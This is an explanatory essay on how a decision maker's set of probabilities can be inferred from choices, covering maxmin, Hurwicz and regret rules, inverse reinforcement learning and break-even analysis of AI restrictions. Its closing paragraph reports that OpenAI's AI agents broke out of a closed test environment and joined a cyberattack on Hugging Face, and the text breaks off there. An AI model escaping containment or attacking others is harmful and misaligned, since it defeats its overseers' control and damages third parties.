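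Another remedy uses people's attempts to influence what happens, an idea that Jacques Drèze introduced in 1961. Suppose that a dollar is worth the same to the town in both states but that we don't know D. A levee would lower the probability of a flood by 0.01 under each of the town's priors, and the town would pay up to 5 for it. The levee reduces the town's highest expected damage by 0.01 · D, whatever the probability was before, so 0.01 · D is 5 and D is 500. Since bD is between 10 and 25, b is between 0.02 and 0.05.

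Karni's own model combines influence with new information. A person chooses an action and a bet together, such as starting to exercise and buying life insurance, and revises both choices as she learns more. Karni shows that bets under any one action can't distinguish the true probabilities from the rescaled ones, because both lead to the same betting preferences after every piece of news. Comparing actions can distinguish them, because the rescaling affects different actions unequally. The probabilities are then unique if the person updates by Bayes' rule, the observer knows how likely each piece of news would be under each outcome, and the news is sufficiently varied. The model also assumes that how strongly she prefers one payoff to another, given an outcome, doesn't depend on the action that led to it. As Tsakas notes, methods based on influence can't reveal beliefs about facts that are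 already settled.

Tsakas reviews two other approaches. One makes the monetary stakes so large that they outweigh whatever else the person cares about, which requires enormous or hypothetical payments. The other, which Jay Lu proposed in 2019, relies on how a person's choices vary over many independent draws of a signal, so it can't be applied to a one-off event such as the husband's recovery.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else, called a *proxy*. Suppose the husband enters a clinical trial that gives him a new drug with 50% probability and a placebo otherwise. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. We can therefore offer her bets on whether he received the drug, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't. Each set of bets pays out in only one state, so the value of money in that state cancels out.

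Suppose the bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Let r be her probability that he recovers in the trial. Since the overall chance of the drug is 0.5,

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 0.25. The probability that he receives the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is her probability of recovery without the drug.

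The method needs four conditions:

- The person has no stake in the proxy once she knows the state.
- Some event about the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- Her probabilities for the proxy match known odds.
- Her beliefs about the proxy differ enough between states. With two states, any difference will do.

Choices can sometimes refute the first three conditions but can never confirm them. If the drug had lasting side effects, for instance, the wife would care whether her husband had taken it even after he recovered. Tsakas argues that an observer can look for a proxy that plausibly meets the conditions, much as econometricians look for a suitable instrumental variable.

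The theorem also assumes a single prior. If the wife used maxmin and had a lot at stake in her husband's recovery, she would evaluate small bets on the drug under the prior that makes recovery least likely. If there is only one such prior, and all her priors give the drug a probability of one half, calculating r would yield her lower probability of recovery in the trial but not her upper one.

### How several priors can help

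Having more than one prior can actually make it easier to separate probability from value. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to the town after a flood as in a dry year, and its prior set contains every flood probability from 0.2 to 0.4. An act that pays x in a flood and y otherwise is worth

min over p from 0.2 to 0.4 of 2px + (1 − p)y.

The town's indifference curves have kinks where every prior gives an act the same expected utility. This happens at y = 2x, where acts pay twice as much in dry years as in flood years, rather than at hedged acts. The location of the kinks shows how much more a dollar is worth after a flood, and the slopes on either side then give the two probabilities. With a single prior there are no kinks, and the slope gives only a combination of the probability and the value of a dollar.

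A finite record can show signs of this. This town would buy exactly twice as much dry-year payoff as flood payoff whether the normalized price of flood payoffs was 0.4 or 0.5. If the observer assumed that a dollar was worth the same in both states and that the town valued payoffs linearly, no prior set would fit both choices.

Mononen proves that the complete maxmin ranking uniquely determines the prior set and the state-dependent utilities, apart from the utilities' common scale and zero point, if the prior set is *full-dimensional*. With two states, this means that the set contains more than one prior. With three, it must cover an area, not just a line.

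Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones doesn't meet this condition, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. We could double that to 2/3 and halve each prior's probabilities of black and yellow. The choices would stay the same if a prize were worth half as much as before when the ball is red and twice as much otherwise.

Baccelli had argued for a similar conclusion by noting that maxmin evaluates different acts under different priors, so a rescaling that works for one act may fail for another. Mononen shows that Baccelli's identification result is incorrect, but Mononen's own theorem supports the conclusion for full-dimensional prior sets. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) also separates imprecise beliefs from state-dependent tastes. As Mononen explains, Hill assumes that the best and worst acts each have the same utility in every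 state.

None of this rescues the observer of the town's building projects, which all do worse in a flood and so never reach a kink.

### Different rules can produce the same record

Now suppose we know that D is 100 and that a dollar is worth the same in both states, but we no longer know whether the town uses maxmin. One alternative is the *Hurwicz rule*, also called α-maxmin, which values an act at a weighted average of its worst and best expected payoffs over the prior set. A weight of 1 on the worst expected payoff gives maxmin.

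| Rule | Flood probabilities in the prior set | Value of a project that gains g in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.12 only | g − 12 |
| Maxmin | 0.05 to 0.12 | g − 12 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.4 on the worst case | 0 to 0.3 | g − 12 |

Under the Hurwicz rule, the project is worth g − 30 at worst and g at best, so its value is 0.4(g − 30) + 0.6g = g − 12. Towns with these three rules would make the same decision about every project that does worse in a flood. All of them would reject the project if g were 10 and accept it if g were 25.

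*Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference* (Bose and Daripa, 2016) explains that when all the bets are on the same side of an event, a person who uses the Hurwicz rule behaves as if she had a single prior, which mixes her probabilities with her attitude to ambiguity. An observer who wrongly assumes maxmin in the example would take 0.12 to be the upper probability of a flood, but the true upper probability could be anything from 0.12 to 1, depending on the Hurwicz weight. Baccelli raises a similar concern about maxmin itself, since the prior set we recover from choices may reflect aversion to uncertainty as well as belief.

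Another possibility is that the town wants to avoid regret. An act's *regret* under a given prior is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best available act. A town that uses *minimax regret* picks the act whose highest regret over the prior set is lowest. The project that gains 10 or loses 90 has an expected payoff of 10 − 100p, so it breaks even when p is 0.1. Suppose the town's probabilities run from a to b, where a < 0.1 < b.

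1. If the town rejects the project, its regret is highest at p = a, where it forgoes 10 − 100a.
2. If it accepts, its regret is highest at p = b, where it expects to lose 100b − 10.
3. It rejects if 10 − 100a ≤ 100b − 10, which means that (a + b)/2 ≥ 0.1.

The rejection therefore implies that the midpoint of the interval is at least 0.1. We learn nothing more about b alone, which we had already assumed to be above 0.1. Towns with probabilities from 0.09 to 0.12 and from 0 to 0.9 would both reject the project.

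The answer changes if we measure regret state by state. Rejecting the project then causes a regret of 10 in a dry year and none in a flood, while accepting it causes a regret of 90 in a flood and none in a dry year. The highest expected regret is 10(1 − a) for rejecting and 90b for accepting, so the town rejects if a + 9b ≥ 1. Consider a town whose probabilities run from 0 to 0.15:

| Rule | Condition for rejecting the project | Decision |
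|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | b ≥ 0.1 | Reject |
| Minimax regret, with regret measured under each prior | (a + b)/2 ≥ 0.1 | Accept |
| Minimax regret, with regret measured in each state | a + 9b ≥ 1 | Reject |

It isn't enough to know that a decision maker minimizes regret. The observer also has to know what she compares her payoff with.

### Why budget choices can't detect uncertainty aversion

Budget choices rule out more prior sets than yes-or-no decisions do, but they only partly help to distinguish these rules. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with linear payoffs and unrestricted trading, any record that fits homothetic and translation-invariant preferences also fits maxmin. The Hurwicz rule has both properties, because doubling an act doubles its best and worst expected payoffs, and adding a sure payment raises both by the same amount. So some maxmin prior set fits any finite record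 of such choices by a Hurwicz decision maker, even one who sometimes likes uncertainty.

A budget choice shows only that every act she likes better costs more than her budget. Suppose one of her indifference curves has a dent, a stretch where she would rather hold either of two acts than a mixture of them. She will never choose an act inside the dent, because at any prices some other affordable act is better. An observer who fills in the dent gets preferences that satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion and still explain every choice. A dent can also leave her with no best affordable act. The Hurwicz town with a weight of 0.4, for example, would want to trade flood contracts on an unlimited scale at any price, so it would leave no record of finite choices.

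Chambers and colleagues prove a parallel result that drops homotheticity. Maxmin then gives way to *variational preferences*, which value an act x at

min over π of [π · x + c(π)],

where c(π) is a penalty that makes some priors count for less. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside Π and infinite outside it. A record fits variational preferences exactly when, for every cycle of occasions, the following sum is not negative: at each occasion's normalized prices, take the cost of the next occasion's act minus the cost of the act chosen there, and add up these differences. Any record that fits translation-invariant preferences passes this test, so uncertainty aversion is again undetectable.

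The same data can still test homotheticity. Suppose a trader chooses (4, 2) when the normalized price of state 1 is 0.5, and (7, 2) when it is 0.4. The first act cost 3 and would have cost 2.8 on the second occasion, so the record fails the test for maxmin. Variational preferences can explain it, for example if she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.5, with a penalty that rises evenly from 0 at 0.5 to 0.3 at 0.4. When her bet on state 1 is large enough, the more pessimistic probability gives the lower value even after the penalty is added. Rejecting maxmin because of this record would therefore not show that the trader was indifferent to uncertainty.

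### Choices that would separate the rules

The simplest addition to the town's record is an offer that pays more in a flood. Suppose the town has nothing else at stake and considers one offer at a time. It can buy or sell a contract that pays 100 after a flood.

| Rule | Flood probabilities | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.12 only | 12 | 12 |
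| Maxmin | 0.05 to 0.12 | 12 | 5 |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.4 on the worst case | 0 to 0.3 | 12 | 18 |
| Minimax regret, with regret measured under each prior | 0 to 0.24 | 12 | 12 |

The town buys the contract at a price of 15 only under the Hurwicz rule, and declines it at a price of 8 only under maxmin.

These offers don't separate minimax regret from expected utility, because with two options the regret rule uses the midpoint of the interval. A third option can separate them. Suppose the town can do nothing, build the project that gains 10 or loses 90, or build a version three times as large that gains 30 or loses 270. With probabilities from 0 to 0.24, the highest regret is 30 for doing nothing, 20 for the original project and 42 for the large one. The town therefore builds the original project, though it would have rejected it if the large version were unavailable. A town following any of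 the other three rules would not change its mind in this way, because each of those rules gives an act a value that doesn't depend on the menu.

Maxmin can be harder to distinguish from the Hurwicz rule when the weight on the worst case is above one half. Suppose the weight is 0.75 and the probabilities run from 0 to 0.4. The town then sells the contract at 30 or more and buys it at 10 or less, as would a maxmin town with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3. With two states and linear payoffs, the two towns value every act the same, so they cannot be distinguished by any choices that involve only floods and dry years.

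Acts with three states can reveal the difference. Suppose a Hurwicz decision maker has the same weight of 0.75 and her prior set contains every prior. She values (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) at 2.5 each but (0, 5, 5) at only 1.25. She would choose either of the first two acts over a sure 2, but a sure 1.5 over the third. These choices are inconsistent with maxmin, because (0, 5, 5) is an equal mixture of two acts that are worth at least 2 each. A few choices from small menus can therefore show a departure from uncertainty aversion that no unrestricted budget choice would.

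Bose and Daripa propose measuring the weight with a separate bet. The experimenter sets the chance of winning somewhere between two announced limits, say 0.2 and 0.6, without saying how. If the person finds this bet just as good as a known 30% chance of the same prize, her weight on the worst case is 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Combined with her buying price of 10 and selling price of 30 for the flood contract, this weight implies that her flood probabilities run from 0 to 0.4.

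The inference assumes that she considers every number in the announced range possible and applies the same weight to floods as to the experimenter's bet. If she suspects that the experimenter chose a number near the middle, the observer will infer the wrong weight and therefore the wrong prior set. Bose and Daripa also have to exclude a weight of one half. At that weight, her buying and selling prices both equal 100 times the midpoint of her interval, so no bet on the flood can reveal how wide the interval is.

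## Can more or better-chosen observations pin the prior set down?

After the trader's two choices in the market with three candidates, the observer knew her upper probabilities for states 1 and 2 but almost nothing about state 3. Seeing her buy (0, 5, 5) a hundred more times at the same prices would not help, but asking her two new questions would. Suppose the observer again knows that she uses maxmin and values payoffs linearly, and asks for the lowest sure payment she would accept in place of each of two acts. If she names 1.5 for (0, 0, 10), her lower probability for state 3 is 0.15. If she names 6 for (10, 10, 0), which pays unless state 3 occurs, her upper probability for state 3 is 0.4.

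### Why a complete ranking determines the set

According to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, only one closed, convex prior set can represent a person's complete ranking of acts, unless she is indifferent among all of them. For every act f, her ranking includes a hedged act that she finds equally good. The utility of that hedged act is V(f), the lowest expected utility of f over her prior set Π. Her ranking of hedged acts also reveals her utility function, apart from its scale and zero point, because Gilboa and Schmeidler let payoffs be lotteries with known odds.

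No prior in Π gives f an expected utility below its value V(f), and at least one gives it exactly V(f). So each value confines Π to the half-space π · f ≥ V(f) and requires Π to touch the boundary.

Because Π is closed and convex, a plane separates it from any prior outside it. This plane corresponds to an act whose expected utility under the outside prior is below the act's value, which rules that prior out. If two prior sets differ, one contains a prior outside the other, so some act has different values under the two sets. The values of all acts together therefore determine the set.

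With a finite number of acts, the result depends on which ones the observer asks about. Consider the person from the first section whose prior set is a triangle with corners A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and C = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). The values of all her bets on events can't distinguish this triangle from the larger set that contains every prior with state probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5. Some other acts can:

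| Acts | Value of each | What the values show |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 30), (30, 10, 0), (0, 30, 10) | 11 | The set lies inside the triangle and touches all three sides |
| (0, 100, 50), (50, 0, 100), (100, 50, 0) | 40 | The set contains all three corners |

The first three values alone are also consistent with smaller sets. For example, the line from A to the middle of the opposite side touches all three sides of the triangle. The value of (0, 100, 50) shows that A belongs to the set, because no other prior in the triangle gives this act an expected payoff as low as 40. The last two acts do the same for B and C, so six exact values determine the whole set.

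This works only because the set has a few corners and the observer happened to ask about acts that match its sides and corners. If the set is a disc, each exact value gives a half-space whose boundary touches the disc at a single point. Six acts in evenly spaced directions confine the set to a hexagon whose corners extend beyond the disc by 15% of its radius. Twelve acts reduce this to 3.5% and 24 acts to 0.9%, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

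No finite number of yes-or-no choices even gives an act's exact value. If an act is worth somewhere between 0 and 100, the observer can offer a sure 50 instead, then 25 or 75 depending on the choice, and so on. Ten such choices narrow the value to a range of about 0.1.

### When a growing record leads to the right preference

Whether this remaining uncertainty disappears as the record grows depends on which preferences the observer is prepared to rule out in advance. Chambers and colleagues give the example of Bob, who chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger one. The experimenter offers him many pairs of numbers, none of which includes 0.

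After any finite number of choices, the smallest number offered is still above 0. The record therefore also fits somebody who likes 0 as much as 1, and who likes numbers less and less as they rise from 0 to some turning point, then more and more after that. The turning point only has to lie below every number Bob has seen. As smaller numbers appear in the record, the observer can move it closer to 0, so a preference of this kind always fits. But it never approaches Bob's true preference, because it always makes 0 one of the best numbers instead of the worst.

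*Preference Identification* contains a more extreme result. Whatever continuous preference a person has over a range of bundles, an observer can fit each finite record of her choices perfectly with a continuous preference, chosen so that the fitted preferences approach complete indifference as the record grows. This is possible even though continuity would be enough to determine her preference if the observer had her ranking of the whole infinite list of bundles used in the experiment.

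Chambers and colleagues prove that these problems disappear under three main conditions:

- Every preference that the observer considers is *locally strict*. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives as close as we like to x and y for which the first is strictly better.
- The class of preferences is closed, so a sequence of preferences in the class can't converge to one outside it.
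- The alternatives in the experiment eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and the person eventually compares every pair of them.

Whichever preference from the class the observer then picks to fit the record at each stage, the picks converge to the same preference as the record grows. The observer doesn't need to know when the person was indifferent. Bob's example violates the second condition, because the misleading preferences are locally strict but their limit is not.

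Maxmin satisfies the first two conditions if there are finitely many states and the person values payoffs linearly. Adding a small sure payment to an act always makes it strictly better, and the limit of a sequence of prior sets is another prior set. When the preferences converge, so do the values of each act, and therefore the prior sets. So an observer who asks sufficiently varied questions will recover the prior set in the limit. If the person has a locally strict preference that isn't maxmin, the observer will eventually reach a finite record that no prior set fits.

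The third condition excludes the town's flood-plain projects, since no sequence of them comes close to an act that pays more in a flood. When payoffs are lotteries and the observer doesn't know the utility function, *Preference Identification* still proves convergence for preferences that favour better lotteries, but the result requires the observer to see when the person is indifferent. The paper also warns that utility functions fitted to the data may not converge even when the preferences they represent do.

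People also make mistakes, so eventually no preference in the class may fit all the recorded choices. Chambers and colleagues then choose the preference that disagrees with the fewest of them. They show that it converges to the true one if the experimenter draws the questions at random from all alternatives, ties almost never occur, and the person is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes.

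How many questions this takes depends on how easily two preferences can be told apart. Every preference that differs from the true one by more than the observer can tolerate agrees with the person's answers less often than the true one does. Call the smallest such gap in agreement r. The number of questions needed grows at most in proportion to 1/r², so halving r multiplies this limit by four. The result requires a theory that can't explain every possible pattern of answers once there are enough questions. Maxmin with two states meets this requirement.

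### Learning a prior set from demonstrations

Engineers who want a robot to predict what people will do face much the same problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a computer observes someone's actions and infers the costs she is trying to minimize. Most methods assume she knows the probabilities and considers only the expected cost. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assumed instead that she minimizes the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions. This is the maxmin rule applied to costs, and the "risk envelope" they tried to recover is the prior set.

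Suppose a driver is following another car. The best gap would be 10 metres if the other car keeps its speed and 20 metres if it brakes, and her cost is the square of the difference between her gap and the best one. She chooses a gap of 13 metres, so her cost is 9 if the car ahead keeps its speed and 49 if it brakes. If the observer knows these costs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with the set of all priors.
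2. It looks for the priors under which a small change in her action would not reduce the expected cost. Here, that requires 3(1 − p) = 7p, where p is the probability of braking, so p is 0.3.
3. It calculates the expected cost of her action under that prior, which is 21. If several priors satisfy the condition, it uses the one with the highest expected cost.
4. It removes every prior under which her action would cost more than this. Since 9(1 − p) + 49p can't exceed 21, p is at most 0.3.
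5. It repeats the process for the next action and keeps only the priors that survive every step.

Each demonstration gives one half-space. The intersection of these half-spaces always contains the true prior set, so it is an outer limit on that set, like the largest set that fits a record of budget choices. When there are more states than quantities the person can adjust, step 2 may leave many priors, which makes the half-space less informative. Singh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated decision maker with three states and five quantities to adjust. The outer limit was close to the true set after about 20 demonstrations, and the errors in predicting new actions were already small after 10.

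They also proved that the algorithm will eventually predict the person's actions exactly in any region where the demonstrations come arbitrarily close to every situation, provided that the costs are known and strictly convex and every action is optimal. Even then, the algorithm may not recover her prior set.

The driver's choice implies that her upper probability of braking is 0.3, but her lower probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3. She would choose a gap of 13 metres in every case, so an observer who sees only situations like this one could predict her perfectly without learning whether she has more than one prior. To find out, the observer would need a situation in which she does worse if the car ahead does *not* brake. Suppose she also loses 100 if it keeps its speed. She would then use her lower probability, a, and choose a gap of 10 + 10a metres, which is 13 if her only prior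 is 0.3 but 11 if her lower probability is 0.1.

If the observer doesn't know how much weight the driver gives to different costs, the conditions in step 2 involve only products of weights and probabilities. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown. The resulting limits on the products are enough to predict actions, but the observer may not be able to separate the weights from the probabilities. This is a version of the problem of state-dependent utility.

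In their experiment with human drivers, ten participants sat in a driving simulator and tried to stay close behind an erratic car without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

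The half-space method was impractical here because a driver plans several steps ahead, and an observer can't see what she would have done if the other car had behaved differently. Singh and colleagues instead looked for the cost weights and the limits on each manoeuvre's probability that made the observed driving most likely. They note that this method no longer guarantees convergence or an estimate that contains the true set. It can also estimate only sets that are fully described by the upper and lower probabilities of the four manoeuvres.

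For all ten participants, the model predicted the distance between the cars 2.6% to 22% better than a risk-neutral model did. One participant usually stayed about six car lengths behind. In that participant's estimated set, the probability of braking was between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3.

These results are weak evidence that the participants had several priors. The risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, so a single mistaken prior for each participant might explain much of the improvement over it. The experiment also had no separate measure of the participants' beliefs. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the model's errors for the cautious driver to overfitting and suggest that more data would have narrowed the range for braking.

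### Redundant demonstrations and better questions

Many demonstrations give no information beyond the earlier ones, just as the trader's value for (0, 10, 10) follows from her value for (0, 5, 5). *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which the 10th and 29th demonstrations shrank the estimated set but the 31st and 47th did not change it.

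A robot can sometimes avoid this, because its own behaviour shapes the situations people respond to. If the robot drives the car in front, it can choose a manoeuvre that makes the driver behind take a more informative decision. The costs of an action in the different states determine the direction of the resulting cut through the set of priors, so the robot can know the direction before it calculates where the cut will fall. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a list of the directions that have already reduced the set. For each possible manoeuvre, the robot simulates actions the person might take next and compares the directions of their cuts with those on the list. It then chooses a manoeuvre at random, with higher probability for those likely to produce new directions.

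They tested the method on six simulated decision makers with three states each, and repeated every test 30 times. The robot's predictions improved faster than with the original algorithm, and the results varied less between repetitions. They showed faster learning only for these simulated people. When they tried the method with a driving simulator, they didn't compare the two methods on the same people, because participants tend to change their driving style from one session to the next. Instead, they analysed one continuous session and found that their method would have favoured the manoeuvres that turned out to be informative.

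Both methods assume that the prior set stays the same throughout the session. A driver who sees the other car brake repeatedly may come to expect it to brake. If her set changes, an observer who combines old and new half-spaces may rule out priors that she now holds, and asking more questions would then make the estimate worse.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) gives the observer even more control. The observer sets the probability of each outcome under each action, sees which action the person chooses, and uses that choice to design the next question. The person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, but the observer doesn't know how much more, or how bad she considers each outcome.

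Cheng and colleagues assume that the true combination of costs and weights is on a finite list of candidates. For any two candidates, under some technical conditions, the observer can find a question to which they imply different answers. Random questions therefore identify the right candidate in the limit, and in simulations well-designed questions identified it much faster. After a wrong prediction, the observer treats a candidate as less likely but doesn't eliminate it, which allows for occasional mistakes. Cheng and colleagues restrict the problem this way partly because research on it is at an early stage. They say it is largely unresolved when observed choices identify a general coherent risk measure, and therefore a general prior set.

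### Choosing the set nearest to a reference

An observer who can't ask more questions may still need a single answer. *Inverse optimization* looks for an objective that would make a person's observed decisions optimal. Li applies it to risk attitudes by starting with a reference, such as a standard measure used in finance, and changing it only as much as needed to fit those decisions. The reference may be an initial estimate of the person's attitude or a measure that a firm needs for communication.

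The same idea applies to the town that rejected one flood-plain project and accepted another. Those choices imply that its upper probability of a flood is between 0.10 and 0.25. For simplicity, we measure the difference between two ranges of probabilities by how far apart their endpoints are.

| Reference | Nearest range that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.20 only | 0.20 only |
| 0 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

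The first two references already fit the decisions, so the method returns them unchanged. Using the same decisions, one observer concludes that the town has a single prior and another that it has many. In the third row, the decisions lower the upper end to 0.25, but the lower end still comes entirely from the reference.

Delage and Li's largest fitting set would be the range from 0 to 0.25 in every case. The nearest set is a better guess if the reference was good, but neither set adds information about the town. Li notes that the estimate can converge to the true risk function as the person compares more pairs of options, so the reference should matter less as the record grows. But the reference will always matter for features the record never tests, such as the town's lower probability.

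### Measuring the interval for one event

If we need only the upper and lower probabilities of a single event, we can ask about that event directly. Suppose a bag contains yellow and green chips in unknown proportions. We offer a person a choice between a bet on yellow and a bet that pays the same prize with a known probability, and we vary that probability until she is indifferent. The probability at which she is indifferent is her *matching probability* for yellow. Under maxmin, it equals her lower probability of yellow, and her matching probability for green is one minus her upper probability of yellow. We don't need to know her attitude to risk, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

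Under the Hurwicz rule, the matching probabilities also depend on the weight that she gives to the worst case. In an example from Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, they are 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green:

| Weight on the worst case | Implied probability of yellow |
|---|---|
| 1 (maxmin) | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

Asking her to state the interval and paying her for accuracy is not an easy way to learn it. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a 2012 proof that no continuous scoring rule can always give people a strict incentive to report their true probability interval.

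The solution is to compare the bag with an urn whose contents are only partly known. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, at least 50 of them red and at least 10 blue, and the person knows nothing about the other 40. The probability of red is then between 0.5 and 0.9. If she is indifferent between betting on yellow and on red, and between betting on green and on blue, her interval for yellow is also 0.5 to 0.9.

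To see why the weight no longer matters, call it α. Let d be the lower end of the urn's interval minus the lower end of hers, and let e be the same difference for the upper ends. The two indifferences imply that

αd + (1 − α)e = 0 and (1 − α)d + αe = 0.

Adding the equations gives e = −d, and substituting this into the first gives (2α − 1)d = 0. If α is not one half, d and e are both zero, so the intervals are the same.

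Bose and Daripa have to measure the weight before they can calculate the interval. Abdellaoui and colleagues match the event with the urn directly, so they don't need to calculate the weight. Their method also works for some rules in which people distort the upper and lower probabilities before weighting them.

The experimenters find the matching urn in two steps. First, the person makes up to 12 pairs of choices, each comparing the bag with a new urn. If she prefers the urn for both colours, the urn's interval lies inside hers, provided that she puts more than half the weight on the worst case. If she prefers the bag for both, her interval lies inside the urn's. For example, someone with an interval of 0.5 to 0.9 who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case would, for both colours, prefer an urn with an interval of 0.6 to 0.8 to the bag, and the bag to an urn with an interval of 0.4 to 1.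 The experimenters can then infer that her lower probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 and her upper probability is between 0.8 and 1. If she prefers the urn for only one colour, the computer adjusts the minimum numbers of red and blue balls and tries again.

In the second step, the computer uses the result to fill in a longer list of choices. The person checks the list with a slider that has two cursors, one for each minimum, and corrects any choice she disagrees with. At the end, the computer picks one choice at random and pays her according to it. Only the confirmed list affects her payment, so she has no reason to answer strategically in the first step.

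In three experiments, 233 students in France used this method to bet on different kinds of event, with a prize of €20:

| Participants | Event | Median of participants' average interval widths |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Colour of the next chip from a bag | 0.35 |
| 80 | Minimum temperature in Paris on a winter day | 0.23 |
| The same 80 | Minimum temperature in Sydney on a day in the same months | 0.28 |
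| 52 | Another candidate's mark in a maths exam | 0.09 |
| The same 52 | Another candidate's mark for summarizing a text | 0.14 |

All but three of the 233 participants had intervals with a positive average width. The search procedure moves towards single probabilities when it can't find a clear answer, so it is more likely to understate the width than to overstate it. The 52 students in the last experiment had taken both exams. Marks for the summary are harder to predict, and the students' intervals for them were wider on average. The difference between Paris and Sydney was not statistically significant.

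The experiment with bags also varied how much the participants knew. They saw the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, of which either half or a quarter were green. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Half green | A quarter green |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Of the 101 participants, 94 had a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100. In 80% of cases, the interval contained the probability obtained by Bayesian updating from a uniform prior over the possible proportions. When other participants stated their intervals for the same bags, the results were similar after 4 draws. After 100 draws, however, the median widths of the stated intervals were 0.50 and 0.27, compared with 0.10 from the bets. People may exaggerate their uncertainty when they only have to describe it.

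Abdellaoui and colleagues also measured ordinary matching probabilities for the temperatures in Paris. Together with the intervals, these gave a median weight of 0.80 on the worst case. If a person has this weight, an observer who assumes maxmin and uses only her matching probabilities will infer an interval 60% as wide as her actual one. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by assuming that a person's interval is equally wide for every event. The temperature data are consistent with that assumption, but the exam data are not.

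Like Bose and Daripa's bet, the partly known urn can mislead the observer if people don't take the announced interval at face value. Suppose a maxmin decision maker's interval for yellow is 0.6 to 0.8. If she suspects that the unknown balls are fairly evenly mixed, she may treat an announced interval of 0.5 to 0.9 as if it were 0.6 to 0.8. She will then be indifferent between the urn and the bag, and the observer will record an interval twice as wide as hers.

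Participants could also misreport their intervals to influence which choices appear on the final list. Those who did so would give one of three extreme answers: certainly yes, certainly no or completely unknown. Only one participant gave such answers for more than half of the events.

Even perfect answers to questions about two-payoff acts would give only the upper and lower probabilities of events, which are the same for the triangle with corners A, B and C as for the larger set around it. To tell the two sets apart, the observer would need to ask about an act with at least three different payoffs.

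## How much could a record of AI policy decisions reveal about implicit probabilities?

An observer who wants to know how likely a government or an AI company considers an AI disaster has to use the decisions it has already made, because no one can put either through a series of bets on urns. Most of those decisions accept or reject some restriction. They can put limits on the probability if the observer knows what the decision maker would give up under each restriction and what the restriction would prevent.

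### A record with known costs and losses

Suppose an AI disaster that would cause a loss of 100 is possible in any year. A government can prevent it for that year by restricting AI development. In the first year the restriction causes a loss of 1, and the government adopts it. In the second year the only effective restriction causes a loss of 5, and the government declines it. Let b be the government's upper probability of a disaster in a given year. Under maxmin, doing nothing is worth −100b. The first decision implies that 100b is at least 1, and the second that it is at most 5, so b is between 0.01 and 0.05.

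Each limit is the cost of a restriction divided by the loss it would prevent. A different assumption about either number moves the limit:

| Assumption | Lower limit on b | Upper limit on b |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The loss is 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| The declined restriction would avert only half the loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Both restrictions were available in the same year | 0.01 | None |

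In the third row, the government compares −100b with −5 − 50b, so declining shows only that 50b is at most 5. In the last row, it could get the same protection by giving up either 1 or 5, so it would reject the more burdensome restriction whatever it believed. None of these decisions includes an option with a higher payoff in a disaster than without one, so they don't reveal the lower probability, just as the flood-plain projects didn't.

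The calculation also assumes that the government's beliefs were the same in both years. If they may have changed, the first decision shows only that b was at least 0.01 in the first year, and the second only that b was at most 0.05 in the second. If b is known to have risen or stayed the same, both values must still be between 0.01 and 0.05, because b was no higher in the first year than in the second. If b is known to have fallen, neither decision limits b in the other year.

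Regulators calculate the same ratio of cost to loss in *break-even analysis*. When an agency can't estimate the probability of a disaster, it can work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended this method since 2003 for rules whose benefits are hard to quantify, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism. A break-even probability becomes a limit on someone's beliefs only when that person adopts or declines the rule, because people who disagree about the risk can calculate the same figure.

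### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, thousands of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

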